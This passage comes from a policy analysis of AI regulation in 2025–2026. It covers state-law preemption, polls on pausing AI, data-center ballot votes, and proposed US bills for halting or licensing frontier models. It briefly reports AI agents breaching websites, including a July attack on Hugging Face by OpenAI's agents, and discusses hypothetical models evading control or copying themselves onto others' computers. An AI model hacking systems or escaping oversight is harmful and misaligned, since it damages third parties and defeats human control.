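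That margin exaggerates the opposition, because a compromise had just collapsed and even the proposal's main sponsor voted to remove it. But the opposition was broad. It included seventeen Republican governors, state attorneys general from both parties, groups that campaign for children's safety online, and musicians worried about losing laws like Tennessee's, which protects singers from AI copies of their voices. That November, supporters tried to add preemption to the annual defence bill, but failed again.

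Trump then issued an executive order on 11 December 2025 directing the Justice Department to sue states over their AI laws and the Commerce Department to list the "onerous" ones. It also directed agencies to look for grants they could withhold from states with such laws. Bullock (2025) points out in *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order* that a president can't displace state laws by executive order, and that Trump's order didn't claim to. He thought the threat to withhold grants would have the most effect, especially on smaller conservative states that need the money. States could potentially lose more than $21 billion of broadband funding.

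An earlier draft of the order had attacked California's frontier-model law by name, but the signed version didn't mention it. Bullock calls that law light-touch because it mostly requires developers to write and publish the kind of safety plans they already have. New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, later the same month. The industry couldn't prevent that law but did win a weaker version, as lawmakers agreed to cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million.

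Most litigation since then has concerned other subjects. A 2024 Colorado law required developers to guard against discrimination by AI systems used for decisions such as hiring. Musk's company xAI sued over the law in April 2026, and the Justice Department joined the case two weeks later. The National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026) explains the department's argument that the law itself required discrimination, because it made an exception for efforts to increase diversity. That argument would not work against a limit on training compute.

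Colorado agreed not to enforce the law against xAI until the court had ruled on a request for an injunction. The Commerce Department missed its March deadline for the list of onerous laws, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (2026). Sequeira's *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (2026) reports that Colorado had repealed the law by July, although a new federal proposal still singled it out. The lawsuit added pressure, but the state's own politicians had doubted the law from the start. Governor Jared Polis signed it with reservations, and in 2025 legislators postponed its effective date by five months.

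Minnesota has so far kept its ban on AI tools that produce fake nude images of real people. The ban took effect on 1 August 2026, with penalties of $500,000 per violation. xAI sued a few days earlier, and the Justice Department backed the company (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). On 4 September a federal judge refused to block the ban, mainly because xAI had waited almost three months to sue and hadn't shown irreparable harm (AI Challenge Watch, *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*). xAI has appealed, and the judge's reasons leave open whether the ban violates the First Amendment.

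### What protected a rule, and what did not

| Measure | Legal form | What happened | Time taken | Main pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's reporting duty | Executive order | Revoked | Just under 15 months after signing | New president |
| Diffusion Rule | Agency rule | Dropped before companies had to comply | Four months after issue | New president, chipmakers, foreign governments |
| Ban on H200 sales to China | Agency rule | Loosened, then partly offset by new limits | About two years in force | Nvidia |
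| Affiliates Rule | Agency rule | Suspended for a year | Six weeks in force | Trade talks with China |
| White House frontier order | Executive order | Signed with a shorter review | Twelve days' delay | Parts of the AI industry |
| EU high-risk duties | Statute | Postponed by 12 to 16 months | Eight months from proposal to law | European companies, late standards |
| Colorado's discrimination law | State statute | Repealed | About two years after signing | Companies, state politicians, federal lawsuit |
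| California's frontier law | State statute | In force | | Federal preemption efforts failed |

Rules set by statute were the hardest to undo, though they didn't always last. The EU needed eight months to postpone its duties for high-risk AI systems, even with the Commission in favour. If a legislature passed a six-month training halt, opponents working at that pace couldn't repeal it before it expired. A halt based on a president's order or an agency rule would lack that protection. Several of these rules were also repealed, delayed or weakened before companies had to obey them, when no one had yet built a business around them. A halt that took effect immediately would avoid that weakness.

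When governments changed their view of the danger, they mostly made policy stricter. Mythos led a government that disliked regulation to review new models, and worries about Chinese access to chips led it to restrict data centers around the world. Both changes happened without a new president, which suggests that an incident can overcome industry objections for a while.

The rules that survived pressure usually cost large developers little or had organised supporters in both parties. California's law costs developers little, and protecting children has supporters almost everywhere. Limits on chip sales to China cost Nvidia a lot, but they have strong defenders in Congress. A training halt would cost developers far more than any rule in the table, so it would need defenders at least as determined as the opponents of chip sales to China.

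## Who would defend a pause or licensing regime in late 2026

In December 2026, few organized groups wanted a training pause enough to fight for one, even though most Americans thought AI was developing too fast and Democrats who had campaigned against data centers were about to enter Congress as part of a new majority. Mandatory testing or licensing had more potential defenders, but they hadn't agreed on a bill, and President Trump opposed anything that would slow the industry.

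The July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents changed the political debate because it was a real case of a danger that politicians had known mainly from forecasts. *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast* (Pointer, 2026) describes it as one of several incidents in which AI agents breached the websites of companies, research institutions and government agencies. By the end of September, several heads of AI companies had called for slower development, and OpenAI had cancelled the October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model and postponed its stock-market listing. Members of both parties proposed new rules, but Congress went into recess for the midterm elections without passing any.

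### What voters want done

Public concern was already high before the attack. In February, 63 percent of adults thought AI was advancing too quickly, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). In late September, 64 percent thought it was developing too fast, including about three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans, according to a survey covered in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). The two polls offered different answer choices, but their results don't suggest that the attack greatly increased the number of worried people, though it may have made some of them more worried. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53 percent of Democrats and 29 percent of Republicans considered AI's risks very serious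 in September.

Fewer people want a pause. In mid-September the polling firm Public First asked more than 2,000 people in each of six countries whether developers should pause work on more powerful AI. Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026), a Ukrainian report on the poll, puts support for a pause at 45 to 51 percent in every country, including the United States, and support for carrying on at 31 to 40 percent. Trump voters favoured a pause by 44 to 40 percent, yet nearly half of them also thought the United States shouldn't fall behind other countries in AI, even if staying ahead meant taking risks. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) describes a survey of 2,051 adults that week in which people wanted AI to slow down, but very few wanted to stop it completely.

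Safety rules have much more support than a pause. In June, a month before the attack, the AI Policy Institute, which favours such rules, asked 1,007 likely voters to choose between pairs of policies. *The AI Safety Majority* (AI Policy Institute, 2026) reports that they preferred mandatory safety standards to no regulation by 78 to 8 percent, and to a temporary ban on models more powerful than today's by 66 to 21. They preferred the ban to no regulation by 63 to 17. So a pause has a clear majority only when the alternative is to do nothing, and its opponents could weaken support for it by offering testing rules instead. The institute recruited its sample from online volunteers, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the ranking of the policies.

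An earlier poll for the magazine Transformer covered a policy closer to licensing. In January 2025, 73 percent of Americans supported mandatory safety measures combined with government board approval before release, according to *Americans overwhelmingly support AI safety mandates, new poll finds*. Support was 74 percent among both Democrats and Republicans.

But voters don't agree on who should be in charge. In Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*, a December 2025 poll, 28 percent chose the technology industry itself, 26 percent state governments, 24 percent Congress and 11 percent the president. Neither party is widely trusted on AI. Pointer reports that 23 percent thought Democrats would handle it better, 21 percent thought Republicans would, and 39 percent trusted neither.

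Polls on state AI laws differ less than they appear to. TechNet's *National Tracking Poll* (2025), from a lobbying group for technology companies, found that 75 percent of voters wanted a single national AI policy. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, only 16 percent would bar states from regulating AI, but another 50 percent would let states act only until Congress passes a federal law. Together, 66 percent would accept national rules eventually, and most of them want those rules in place before states have to stop.

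### Whether the alarm fades

Only polls that repeat a question can show whether support is fading, and there are few of them.

| Poll | Share who agree | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup | AI does more harm than good | 40% in 2023, 31% in 2025 | 39% in 2026 |
| Fox News | Extremely or very worried about AI | 56% in 2023 | 63% in December 2025 |
| AI Policy Institute | A ban on more powerful AI is better than no regulation | 48% in January 2025 | 63% in June 2026 |

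Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) is the most useful of these because it records both a fall and a rise. Alarm fell nine points between 2023 and 2025, while AI was improving quickly and no halt was in force, then rose almost to its 2023 level. A pause imposed in 2023 would have had to survive that drop. The AI Policy Institute found a larger increase, but its 2026 question described the ban as lasting only until research proved such systems safe, which may have made it more attractive.

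General support for slowing AI development has been steadier. In August 2023, 72 percent of voters wanted slower development and 8 percent wanted it faster, according to Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI*. In several 2026 polls, between 60 and 71 percent agreed that AI was moving too fast or needed to slow down. The lowest figure is from January, in Fox News' *Too Fast, Too Unchecked?* (2026), and the highest is from May, in Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026).

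None of this shows how people would react to the drawbacks of an actual halt. Polls also differ on which age group worries most. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 73 percent of people over 64 were more concerned than excited, compared with 41 percent of those under 35. In the September poll, people under 30 were more likely than older people to say that AI was developing too fast.

### The votes against data centers

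The strongest evidence that voters will act on their views comes from local votes on data centers, though sources count these votes differently. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) lists 41 local measures voted on in ten states on 3 November, and voters favoured limits in 40 of them. Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms* uses a tracker that listed 45, five of which had no results yet. Chen's *Election results 2026* (2026) gives a Ballotpedia total of at least 50, with 46 of the 47 decided measures going against developers. That total covers the whole year, and Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026* (2026) already included a measure that voters in Port Washington, Wisconsin, had approved by April.

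The trackers also define a data-center measure differently. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections*, one included 13 measures that would have permitted construction, where a no vote restricted data centers. Some lists may also count votes to recall local officials. It's safe to say there were between 40 and 46 measures on election day and that the industry lost nearly all of them. Its best-known win was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected an extra review of large industrial projects.

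These votes will do little to stop the training of frontier models. Many of the measures cap a site's power at 25 megawatts or pause approvals for 180 days. On the earlier estimate that a training run of 10^26 operations takes 40 megawatts for 100 days, a 25-megawatt site could still complete one in a little over five months. Developers can also build elsewhere. Tom's Hardware reports that more than 300 local bans had delayed only three projects, totaling 2.3 gigawatts, while the industry expects to bring 38 gigawatts into use by 2027.

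Most of the motives were local too. People in Ohio told a reporter about rising electricity bills, noise, pollution and water use, according to WVXU's *Here's how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026). An organiser in Florida quoted in Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) heard about utility bills at almost every door. A government could satisfy these voters by making data centers pay for their own power, without restricting AI training. Job losses are a separate worry. In Gallup's survey, 79 percent expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, but people who fear for their jobs may want retraining or limits on how employers use AI more than they want a halt to new models.

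The two causes overlap somewhat. Voters who think AI does more harm than good are more likely to oppose a data center nearby, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 57 percent preferred a local ban to a data center with no AI rules. When the alternative was a data center whose AI systems had to meet safety standards, support for the ban fell to 38 percent. About a fifth of voters therefore seem to care about AI rules as well as the data center itself, though the rules in the survey also included job protections.

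In an NBC exit poll, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their choice for Congress (Crowell & Moring, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026). This is a weak mandate for a pause, because the question combined two subjects and let people name as many factors as they liked. In a similar exit poll, CBS News (2026) found that roughly nine in ten voters called government corruption a major factor, and about as many said the same of the cost of living. Most Republicans opposed a data center in their own area but still voted for Republican candidates, so few Republican politicians have so far had to fear losing their voters over AI.

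### Congress, the White House and the states

Lau and colleagues report that Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Even if all of them backed the same bill, they would need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster. They would need 11 Republican senators and as many as 31 House Republicans to override a veto.

Democrats are far from backing the same bill. Senator Sanders, who votes with them, wants to treat AI as a national emergency, and Senator-elect Abdul El-Sayed of Michigan would also ban superintelligence. William Lawrence, who won a House seat in Michigan, called for a pause on AI development. Senator Mark Warner, who may chair the Intelligence Committee, prefers a federal process for testing models. Democrats also disagree about which committee should handle AI. Hakeem Jeffries, the likely next speaker, hasn't ruled out a special panel, but some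 future committee chairs are lobbying against one to protect their own authority.

A few Republicans have joined in. Jay Obernolte of California co-authored the FRONTIER Act, Josh Hawley of Missouri wants companies to be liable when their agents hack someone, and Nathaniel Moran of Texas co-chairs a new House caucus on AI safety with more than two dozen members. But the alliance behind the FRONTIER Act is already fragile. Lau and colleagues cite a report that Lori Trahan, the act's Democratic co-author, may go ahead with a revised version that Obernolte hasn't accepted.

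Senators agree more easily on electricity. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that would, among other things, protect consumers from the energy costs of data centers. Neither chamber has voted on a bill to halt or license frontier models.

President Trump considers AI essential to competing with China and to the stock market. In September he and the heads of six companies, including Altman, Amodei, Musk and Nvidia's Jensen Huang, signed a voluntary accord. AP reports that it relies on internal and external auditors and leaves open the possibility of later regulation. Trump has encouraged what he calls "self-policing" by the industry. In the same month he announced a federal body that he now calls the Super Intelligence Force, and in October he chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead it, according to Gizmodo. This body could eventually supervise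 laboratories, but a president who wants faster development could just as easily use it to promote the industry.

In the September poll, 67 percent of adults disapproved of President Trump's handling of AI. But CBS News (2026) described the election as a referendum on Trump and the economy, and he can interpret it the same way and keep his position on AI.

The states have more room to act. Democrats will hold 30 governorships, and they won the attorney general's office in five more states, including Ohio and Texas. Fox 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026) reports that the governor-elect of Texas, Gina Hinojosa, has called for an immediate moratorium on data centers. Republicans can be as aggressive, as the Florida attorney general's suit against OpenAI shows. State officials are useful allies for a licensing law because they can keep up the pressure while Congress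 is deadlocked. But they might fight a federal licence that overrode their own laws, and members of Congress haven't agreed on whether it should override them.

### Companies, employees and campaign money

Amodei and Altman want a slowdown that binds their rivals too, while Zuckerberg sees little need for one. Employees of the laboratories have at times gone further. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter asking for the right to warn the public about dangers and for protection for critics. That September, more than a hundred current and former employees of several laboratories wrote to California's governor, asking him to sign the bill with the $100 million threshold, which would have imposed safety duties on developers. He vetoed it. Neither letter called for a stop to training. Employees can explain to Congress how a model works,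 but many own shares that a long pause would make less valuable. About 70 percent of voters in both parties support legal protection for whistleblowers at AI companies, according to the AI Policy Institute.

Chipmakers and investors would lose most directly from a pause. Nvidia, the main supplier, is politically weaker than it was a year ago. Its CEO, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November over a personal scandal that had raised security concerns, and the company lost roughly $1 trillion in market value within days. The board reinstated him less than two weeks later, after Trump lobbied the directors. Nvidia lost allies in Congress over the episode, but Trump's lobbying showed how far he would go for the company.

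Opponents of strict rules started with more money. Leading the Future, a political committee launched in August 2025 by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others, began with more than $100 million. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action (separate from the polling firm Public First), which supports candidates who want AI safeguards. Capital B reports that Elon Musk spent $474 million on the midterms, a record for one donor. The money went to Republicans and conservative groups as well as pro-AI candidates, so we can't count it all as spending on AI.

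One campaign group claims that the data center industry and its allies outspent local campaigns by about 100 to 1. That figure may be exaggerated, but the residents won despite the industry's spending because they had an immediate personal reason to organise. Few voters have a comparable stake in whether a laboratory in San Francisco trains its next model.

Irreplaceable, which wants to halt all frontier development, is trying to build that kind of movement anyway. In December it launched a campaign costing at least $1 million and modelled on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s. In 1982 voters approved a nuclear freeze in most of the states where it was on the ballot, and the next year the House passed a non-binding resolution in favour. Ronald Reagan opposed the freeze and neither superpower froze its arsenal, but the movement probably helped push him towards arms talks.

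Other groups ask for less. The Leadership Now Project, an association of business leaders, wants compulsory incident reporting and a government power to halt the release of catastrophically risky models. Incident reporting also appears in the FRONTIER Act and in plans from El-Sayed and Senator Maria Cantwell, which makes it one of the measures most likely to pass. Fewer groups support a power to halt a single model's release, and only the most alarmed want to pause the whole industry.

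### How the coalition scores on the five conditions

A pause fails the first condition, organised beneficiaries, because almost nobody would lose money if it ended. Local opponents of data centers could gain if less training meant less construction, but existing models would still need computing power to serve their users. Licensing does somewhat better because the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute already campaigns for audits of every frontier developer. The limits on data centers may unintentionally benefit owners of existing sites, who could charge higher rents, according to National Law Review. These owners would be unlikely to defend a training halt, since it could leave their buildings half empty.

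The opponents of licensing are divided, with Anthropic and Leading the Future's donors on opposite sides. A pause might unite them again.

Voters in both parties support safety rules by wide margins, but in Congress the third condition is only partly met. It depends on whether Republicans such as Obernolte stay involved after January, when Democrats will control the committees and may prefer a stronger bill to a bipartisan one. A pause has much less Republican support, although a narrow majority of Trump voters with an opinion favour one.

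Neither measure yet has an agency with its own staff and money. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests models only by agreement with developers, and the regulator that Sanders and Casar propose exists only in their bill. Two-thirds of voters in both parties support establishing the center in law. The new Congress could do this by attaching the provision to a spending bill that the President is reluctant to veto. Congress can also use subpoenas to investigate companies without his signature, but an investigation can't require a developer to hold a licence.

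The last condition, that the losers can adapt, favours licensing, though politicians have discussed it less than the others. Warner has proposed a fund to retrain workers who lose jobs to AI, but it wouldn't help the builders, suppliers and shareholders who would lose from a pause. A Chamber of Commerce foundation puts past and planned investment in data centers in Ohio alone at $40 billion through 2030.

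Licensing therefore partly meets some of the conditions, while a pause meets hardly any. Congress could strengthen licensing in 2027 by funding an agency and keeping some Republican support. But Congress can't easily make up for a president who doesn't want to enforce the law, and Trump's term runs until January 2029.

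## How proposed laws try to make halting orders last

A president can decline to use a power that Congress gives him, but Congress can decide how long an order lasts and how a company can overturn it. Like Representative Lieu, the legal research institute LawAI wants a statute to replace improvised powers, and it complains that an earlier government intervention gave the AI company involved no due process. By early December 2026, Congress had five proposals that would either halt frontier models directly or let officials halt them. Any bill that hasn't passed by 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the new Congress.

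### Five bills

The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a developer's work on a particular model, including its training, release and internal use. The AI Kill Switch Act, from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would give the Department of Homeland Security a similar power. The bill would also require developers to keep the technical means to stop a model, cut off its users and suspend risky accounts, according to Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026).

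*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes two newer proposals. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is a licensing law that would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from House Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Celeste Maloy, would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use or release them. It would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation limit how fast a company's models improve, which is closer to a permanent speed limit than to a halt.

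The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Sanders and Representative Casar, would impose a pause without requiring an official to first find a model dangerous. During the pause, The Standard reports, developers could not train, modify or fine-tune covered systems, or deploy unreleased ones. Once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set safety rules, developers would have to submit plans before starting work and get approval before public release, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

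The table includes the European Union's AI Act for comparison.

| Bill or law | Power | Trigger | Duration or timing | Review or testing | Effect on state or national rules | Status, early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Suspend or restrict one developer's model | Imminent catastrophic risk | 45 days, then renewable periods of 90 | Commerce hearing, then a federal court | Displaces some state laws; Trahan's revision keeps stricter ones | In House committee; revision lacks Republican backing |
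| AI Kill Switch Act | Slow, restrict or shut down a system | Risk of catastrophic harm | No limit announced | Commerce and intelligence officials consulted | Lieu opposes a federal ceiling | In House committee |
| MONITOR Act | License releases | Plan to release an advanced model | Until approved | Independent organisations test models | Stricter state laws survive | Introduced in Senate |
| SAFE AI Act | Block releases; issue emergency halts | Unacceptable danger | Halts almost at once; most other rules after 18 months | Government evaluators test models | Stricter state laws survive | Discussion draft |
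| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Pause large training runs; ban superintelligence | Training with at least 10^25 operations | Pause until new department is ready | Department approves plans and releases | | In committee in both chambers |
| EU AI Act | Restrict, withdraw or recall a model | When "necessary and appropriate" | No fixed end | EU courts | Commission alone enforces | Power available since August 2026 |

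### What would justify an order

The July text of the FRONTIER Act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will help kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of a few listed things, such as carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or evading its developer's control.

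Fathom (2026), a non-profit that promotes independent testing of AI, welcomed the bill but wants officials to have tools they can use before a catastrophe is imminent. The bill may already allow earlier action than Fathom thinks. It defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", which, read literally, covers a present risk of a disaster that is some way off. A judge might still interpret "imminent" more strictly. Suppose officials see a 5 percent chance that a model will cause $100 billion of damage within a year. The expected loss of $5 billion would justify an expensive halt, but a developer could reasonably argue that a disaster with a 5 percent chance of happening is not imminent.

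The Kill Switch Act has a different gap. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill counts only incidents that happen outside structured testing, and covers only systems that a company offers to others. The July attack on Hugging Face, which prompted the bill, began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released.

The bills also set different thresholds for which models are large enough to cover. The FRONTIER Act uses 10^26 operations, and the Sanders and Casar bill uses 10^25. The Kill Switch Act covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing at American cloud prices and earned at least $500 million the year before. If an hour on an H100 costs $2 and the chip achieves 40 percent of its rated speed, $100 million buys about 7 × 10^25 operations. If the price halves, $100 million buys twice as many operations,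 and a model just above the old threshold is no longer covered.

Efficiency gains weaken a fixed compute threshold in a similar way. Suppose again that the compute needed for a given ability halves every year. A model that takes 10^26 operations today would take 2.5 × 10^25 in two years, which is below the FRONTIER Act's threshold but above the Sanders and Casar bill's. Two years later it would be below both. The Sanders and Casar bill tries to prevent this by having the new department's head adjust the threshold every year. This would keep the law up to date, but a developer planning a two-year project couldn't be sure whether the law would cover it, and companies would lobby over the number every year. A fixed threshold is easier to obey and to defend in court, as long as the dangerous models are still the ones above it.

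### Who decides, and when a court can step in

Most of these powers would belong to a cabinet secretary whom the president can dismiss. The FRONTIER Act is meant to make the danger harder for that official to ignore. The largest developers would have to hire independent organisations to assess them, and an organisation that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. But under the act the Secretary "may" issue an order and is not required to, so he could read the warning and do nothing.

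If the Secretary does act, courts would have little power to intervene at first. The Secretary could issue a provisional order on a preliminary judgement, without advance notice to the developer if the danger leaves no time for it. The developer would have ten days to ask for a hearing. The Commerce Department would run the hearing itself and would have to show that adequate evidence supports the order. Until there is a final order, no court could review or block the provisional one, except on a claim that the act or the Secretary's authority under it is unconstitutional.

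A provisional order lasts 45 days, which is longer than either the first Gulf drilling moratorium or the restriction on Anthropic's models stayed in force, so a halt as short as those could end before a judge looked at the evidence. Anyone challenging a final order must go to the federal district court in Washington, which has to set a timetable within ten days. The court can set the order aside if it is arbitrary or unlawful, but the order stays in force during the challenge unless the court says otherwise.

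The delay would be expensive for a developer whose model turns out to be harmless. In the earlier invented example, a six-month halt cost each developer $5 billion, or about $1.2 billion for 45 days. Congress could instead require officials to get a judge's permission before any order, as police must for most searches. That would protect developers better, and a judge can sometimes rule within hours. But if a model were copying itself onto other people's computers, even a day might matter, and the judge would have to weigh technical evidence officials had barely had time to collect.

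Compensation might be a better way to protect developers without slowing the government down. The emergency section of the FRONTIER Act offers none. Congress could promise to cover a developer's losses if officials failed to justify an order at the hearing, while a developer whose model was dangerous would get nothing. Bruce Ackerman, the Yale law professor who wants each renewal to require a larger majority, makes a similar case for paying innocent people whom the government detains in an emergency. Officials who might have to ask Congress for $1.2 billion would check their evidence carefully, but they might also hesitate to issue an order that was needed.

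The financial penalties for defying an order are large but may not be enough on their own to make a developer obey. The FRONTIER Act allows up to $10 million per violation for each day, and the Kill Switch Act up to $20 million a day. A single violation lasting 184 days would therefore cost at most $1.84 billion under the FRONTIER Act or $3.68 billion under the Kill Switch Act, less than the $5 billion the developer would lose by obeying. The FRONTIER Act's other penalties probably matter more. A court would be required to order a violator to comply, and anyone who willfully broke an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

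### Orders that somebody has to renew

The FRONTIER Act lets the Secretary renew a 90-day final order any number of times, but each renewal requires a fresh finding. The Secretary must lift the order early if the developer meets its conditions or if the model would no longer be dangerous. A developer that asks for the order to be lifted must get an answer within 14 days.

These rules make an order easier to defend in court, because a judge is more likely to accept a short restriction that officials keep re-examining. They also give developers many opportunities to end the order. To keep a model halted for two years, the Secretary would need a provisional order, a final order and seven renewals. If each renewal independently had a 90 percent chance of going through, the chance of all seven doing so would be about 48 percent. The real figure could be higher, since a secretary who has renewed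 an order six times will probably renew it again. A change of president could make the figure much lower.

Ackerman would give the decision to the legislature. Under the rule he proposed in 2004, after the September 2001 attacks, a president could use emergency powers alone for only a week or two. A simple majority of the legislature could then extend them for about two months. The next two months would need 60 percent, the two after that 70 percent, and every later extension 80 percent. He expected a large majority to agree right after an attack and a growing minority to object as the months passed. The rising thresholds would then end the emergency powers unless nearly everyone still saw a need for them.

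Suppose Congress had adopted this rule before the invented blackout, and every member votes. The President announces his halt on 1 March and can keep it in force without Congress until 15 March.

| Extension | Share needed | House votes | Senate votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 March to 15 May | Majority | 218 | 51 |
| 15 May to 15 July | 60% | 261 | 60 |
| 15 July to 15 September | 70% | 305 | 70 |
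| Each later two months | 80% | 348 | 80 |

Congress would have to extend the halt three times, in March, May and July, for it to last the planned six months, which end on 1 September. The incoming Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, so they could pass the March extension without any Republicans. In May they would be two votes short in the House and four short in the Senate. In July they would need the votes of 46 House Republicans and 14 Republican senators.

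Companies that wanted to end the halt would find it easier each time. They would need 175 House members to block the May extension, 131 to block the one in July and only 88 after that. Ackerman intended this because he was mostly worried about governments holding on to their powers. A rising threshold suits an AI halt less well. If scientists needed nine months to find out how the model escaped, the required majority would rise towards 80 percent while the danger stayed the same.

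Such a rule may also be easy to avoid. South Africa's constitution has a milder version, in which parliament can extend a state of emergency once by a simple majority but needs 60 percent for any later extension. In response to Covid-19 in 2020, the government instead declared a state of disaster under an ordinary statute that let a minister extend it month by month. It lasted about two years without requiring a 60 percent vote. In the United States, Congress could also undo the rule with an ordinary law, since one Congress can't bind the next.

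The FRONTIER Act would address the South African problem by making itself the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Developers could sue to stop anyone who tried another way. But officials could still use export controls as before if they gave a different reason, such as foreign access to the model.

### What sunset clauses have achieved

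A sunset clause ends a measure on a set date unless the legislature renews it. Supporters hope it will force politicians to ask whether the measure is still needed. The best evidence on whether it does comes from individual laws, since nobody seems to have a reliable count of how many sunset clauses legislatures let run out.

Counter-terrorism powers, such as those in the Patriot Act, have often outlived their expiry dates. Britain's Parliament passed a temporary Prevention of Terrorism Act in 1974, about a week after bombs in two Birmingham pubs killed 21 people. It kept renewing or replacing the act until 2000, when it passed a permanent law. Renewal isn't automatic, though. In 2007 Canada's House of Commons voted 159 to 124 to let two powers from 2001 lapse, one for compulsory questioning and one for preventive arrest, although Parliament brought both back in 2013.

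Tax breaks survive too, because the companies that benefit lobby for them. Congress introduced a temporary tax credit for research in 1981, extended it more than a dozen times, and made it permanent in 2015.

Restrictions are harder to keep in place when the people they restrict have organised defenders. In 1994 Congress banned the sale of many new semi-automatic assault weapons for ten years. Around two-thirds of Americans wanted to renew the ban in 2004, and President George W. Bush said he would sign a renewal, but Congress never sent him one. Because the ban would expire on its own, gun owners and manufacturers only had to prevent a vote for renewal, which spared them from having to win a vote for repeal.

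A restriction can lapse even when hardly anyone opposes it. In July 2023 the House voted 409 to 1 to extend a programme that made chemical plants plan for terrorist attacks, and the chemical industry's main trade group supported the extension. But one senator objected to passing it quickly, and the programme expired two days later.

An AI halt would be much more like the weapons ban than the research credit, so a sunset clause would put it at a serious disadvantage. Lawmakers who want a halt to last could write the law so that it continues until a majority votes to end it, though they might need a sunset clause to get the law passed. A licensing law that had gained its own supporters should be easier to renew.

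Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, a halt on a dangerous model would end after 90 days by default, while the limit on state AI laws would last until Congress repealed it. The June draft would have banned state laws about how companies build AI, but that ban would have ended after three years unless Congress renewed it, according to Saxena. The July bill narrowed the ban to state laws on transparency, audits and incident reporting, and dropped the expiry date. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan says it would affect frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois. Trahan's revision would leave stricter state laws in place, so people who want limits on AI could still rely on those laws if federal officials stopped acting.

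### Europe's standing power

The AI Act is already law, and since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce its duties on general-purpose models, meaning models that can do a wide range of tasks. The Commission can demand access to a model to evaluate it. If an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about a risk across the Union, the Commission can tell the developer to add safeguards. Where necessary, it can also have the developer restrict the model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it.

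The Commission can talk to the developer first and accept a binding promise instead of issuing an order. A developer that refuses to comply risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million if that is higher. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $1.5 billion. The developer can challenge the Commission's decision in the EU's courts, but the decision normally stays in force during the case.

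This power is more durable than anything in the FRONTIER Act in several respects. It has no 90-day limit, the Commission can use it without proving that a catastrophe is close, and it doesn't depend on a declared emergency that someone must keep renewing. The European Parliament and the member states would have to change the statute to abolish it.

However, the Commission's power under the AI Act covers less of what developers do. The Act mostly applies to models on the European market and exempts research and development done before a model enters that market. The Commission could keep a dangerous American model away from European customers, but it couldn't stop the developer from training the next one in the United States. The developer might also decide that leaving Europe costs less than obeying. And because the power restricts nothing until the Commission uses it, the Commission would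 still have to confront the companies, and probably the US government, each time it did.

### The six-month halt under two of the bills

The FRONTIER Act would not allow the halt in the form the President wanted. He ordered everyone to stop training models with more than 10^26 operations, but an order under the act has to name a developer and a model, so the Commerce Secretary would need a separate case against each company. The act also defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations. A developer whose new model had so far used only half that many could argue that the Secretary had nothing to halt yet.

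The case against the developer whose model escaped would be fairly strong. But a day without power mostly causes lost business, and the developer's lawyers could argue that this isn't property damage. Officials might then have to show that enough people could die or be seriously hurt in the next blackout. Other developers would say that nobody had shown their models could do the same thing, much as the drilling companies said about their rigs. They would probably win unless government scientists found a fault that the models shared.

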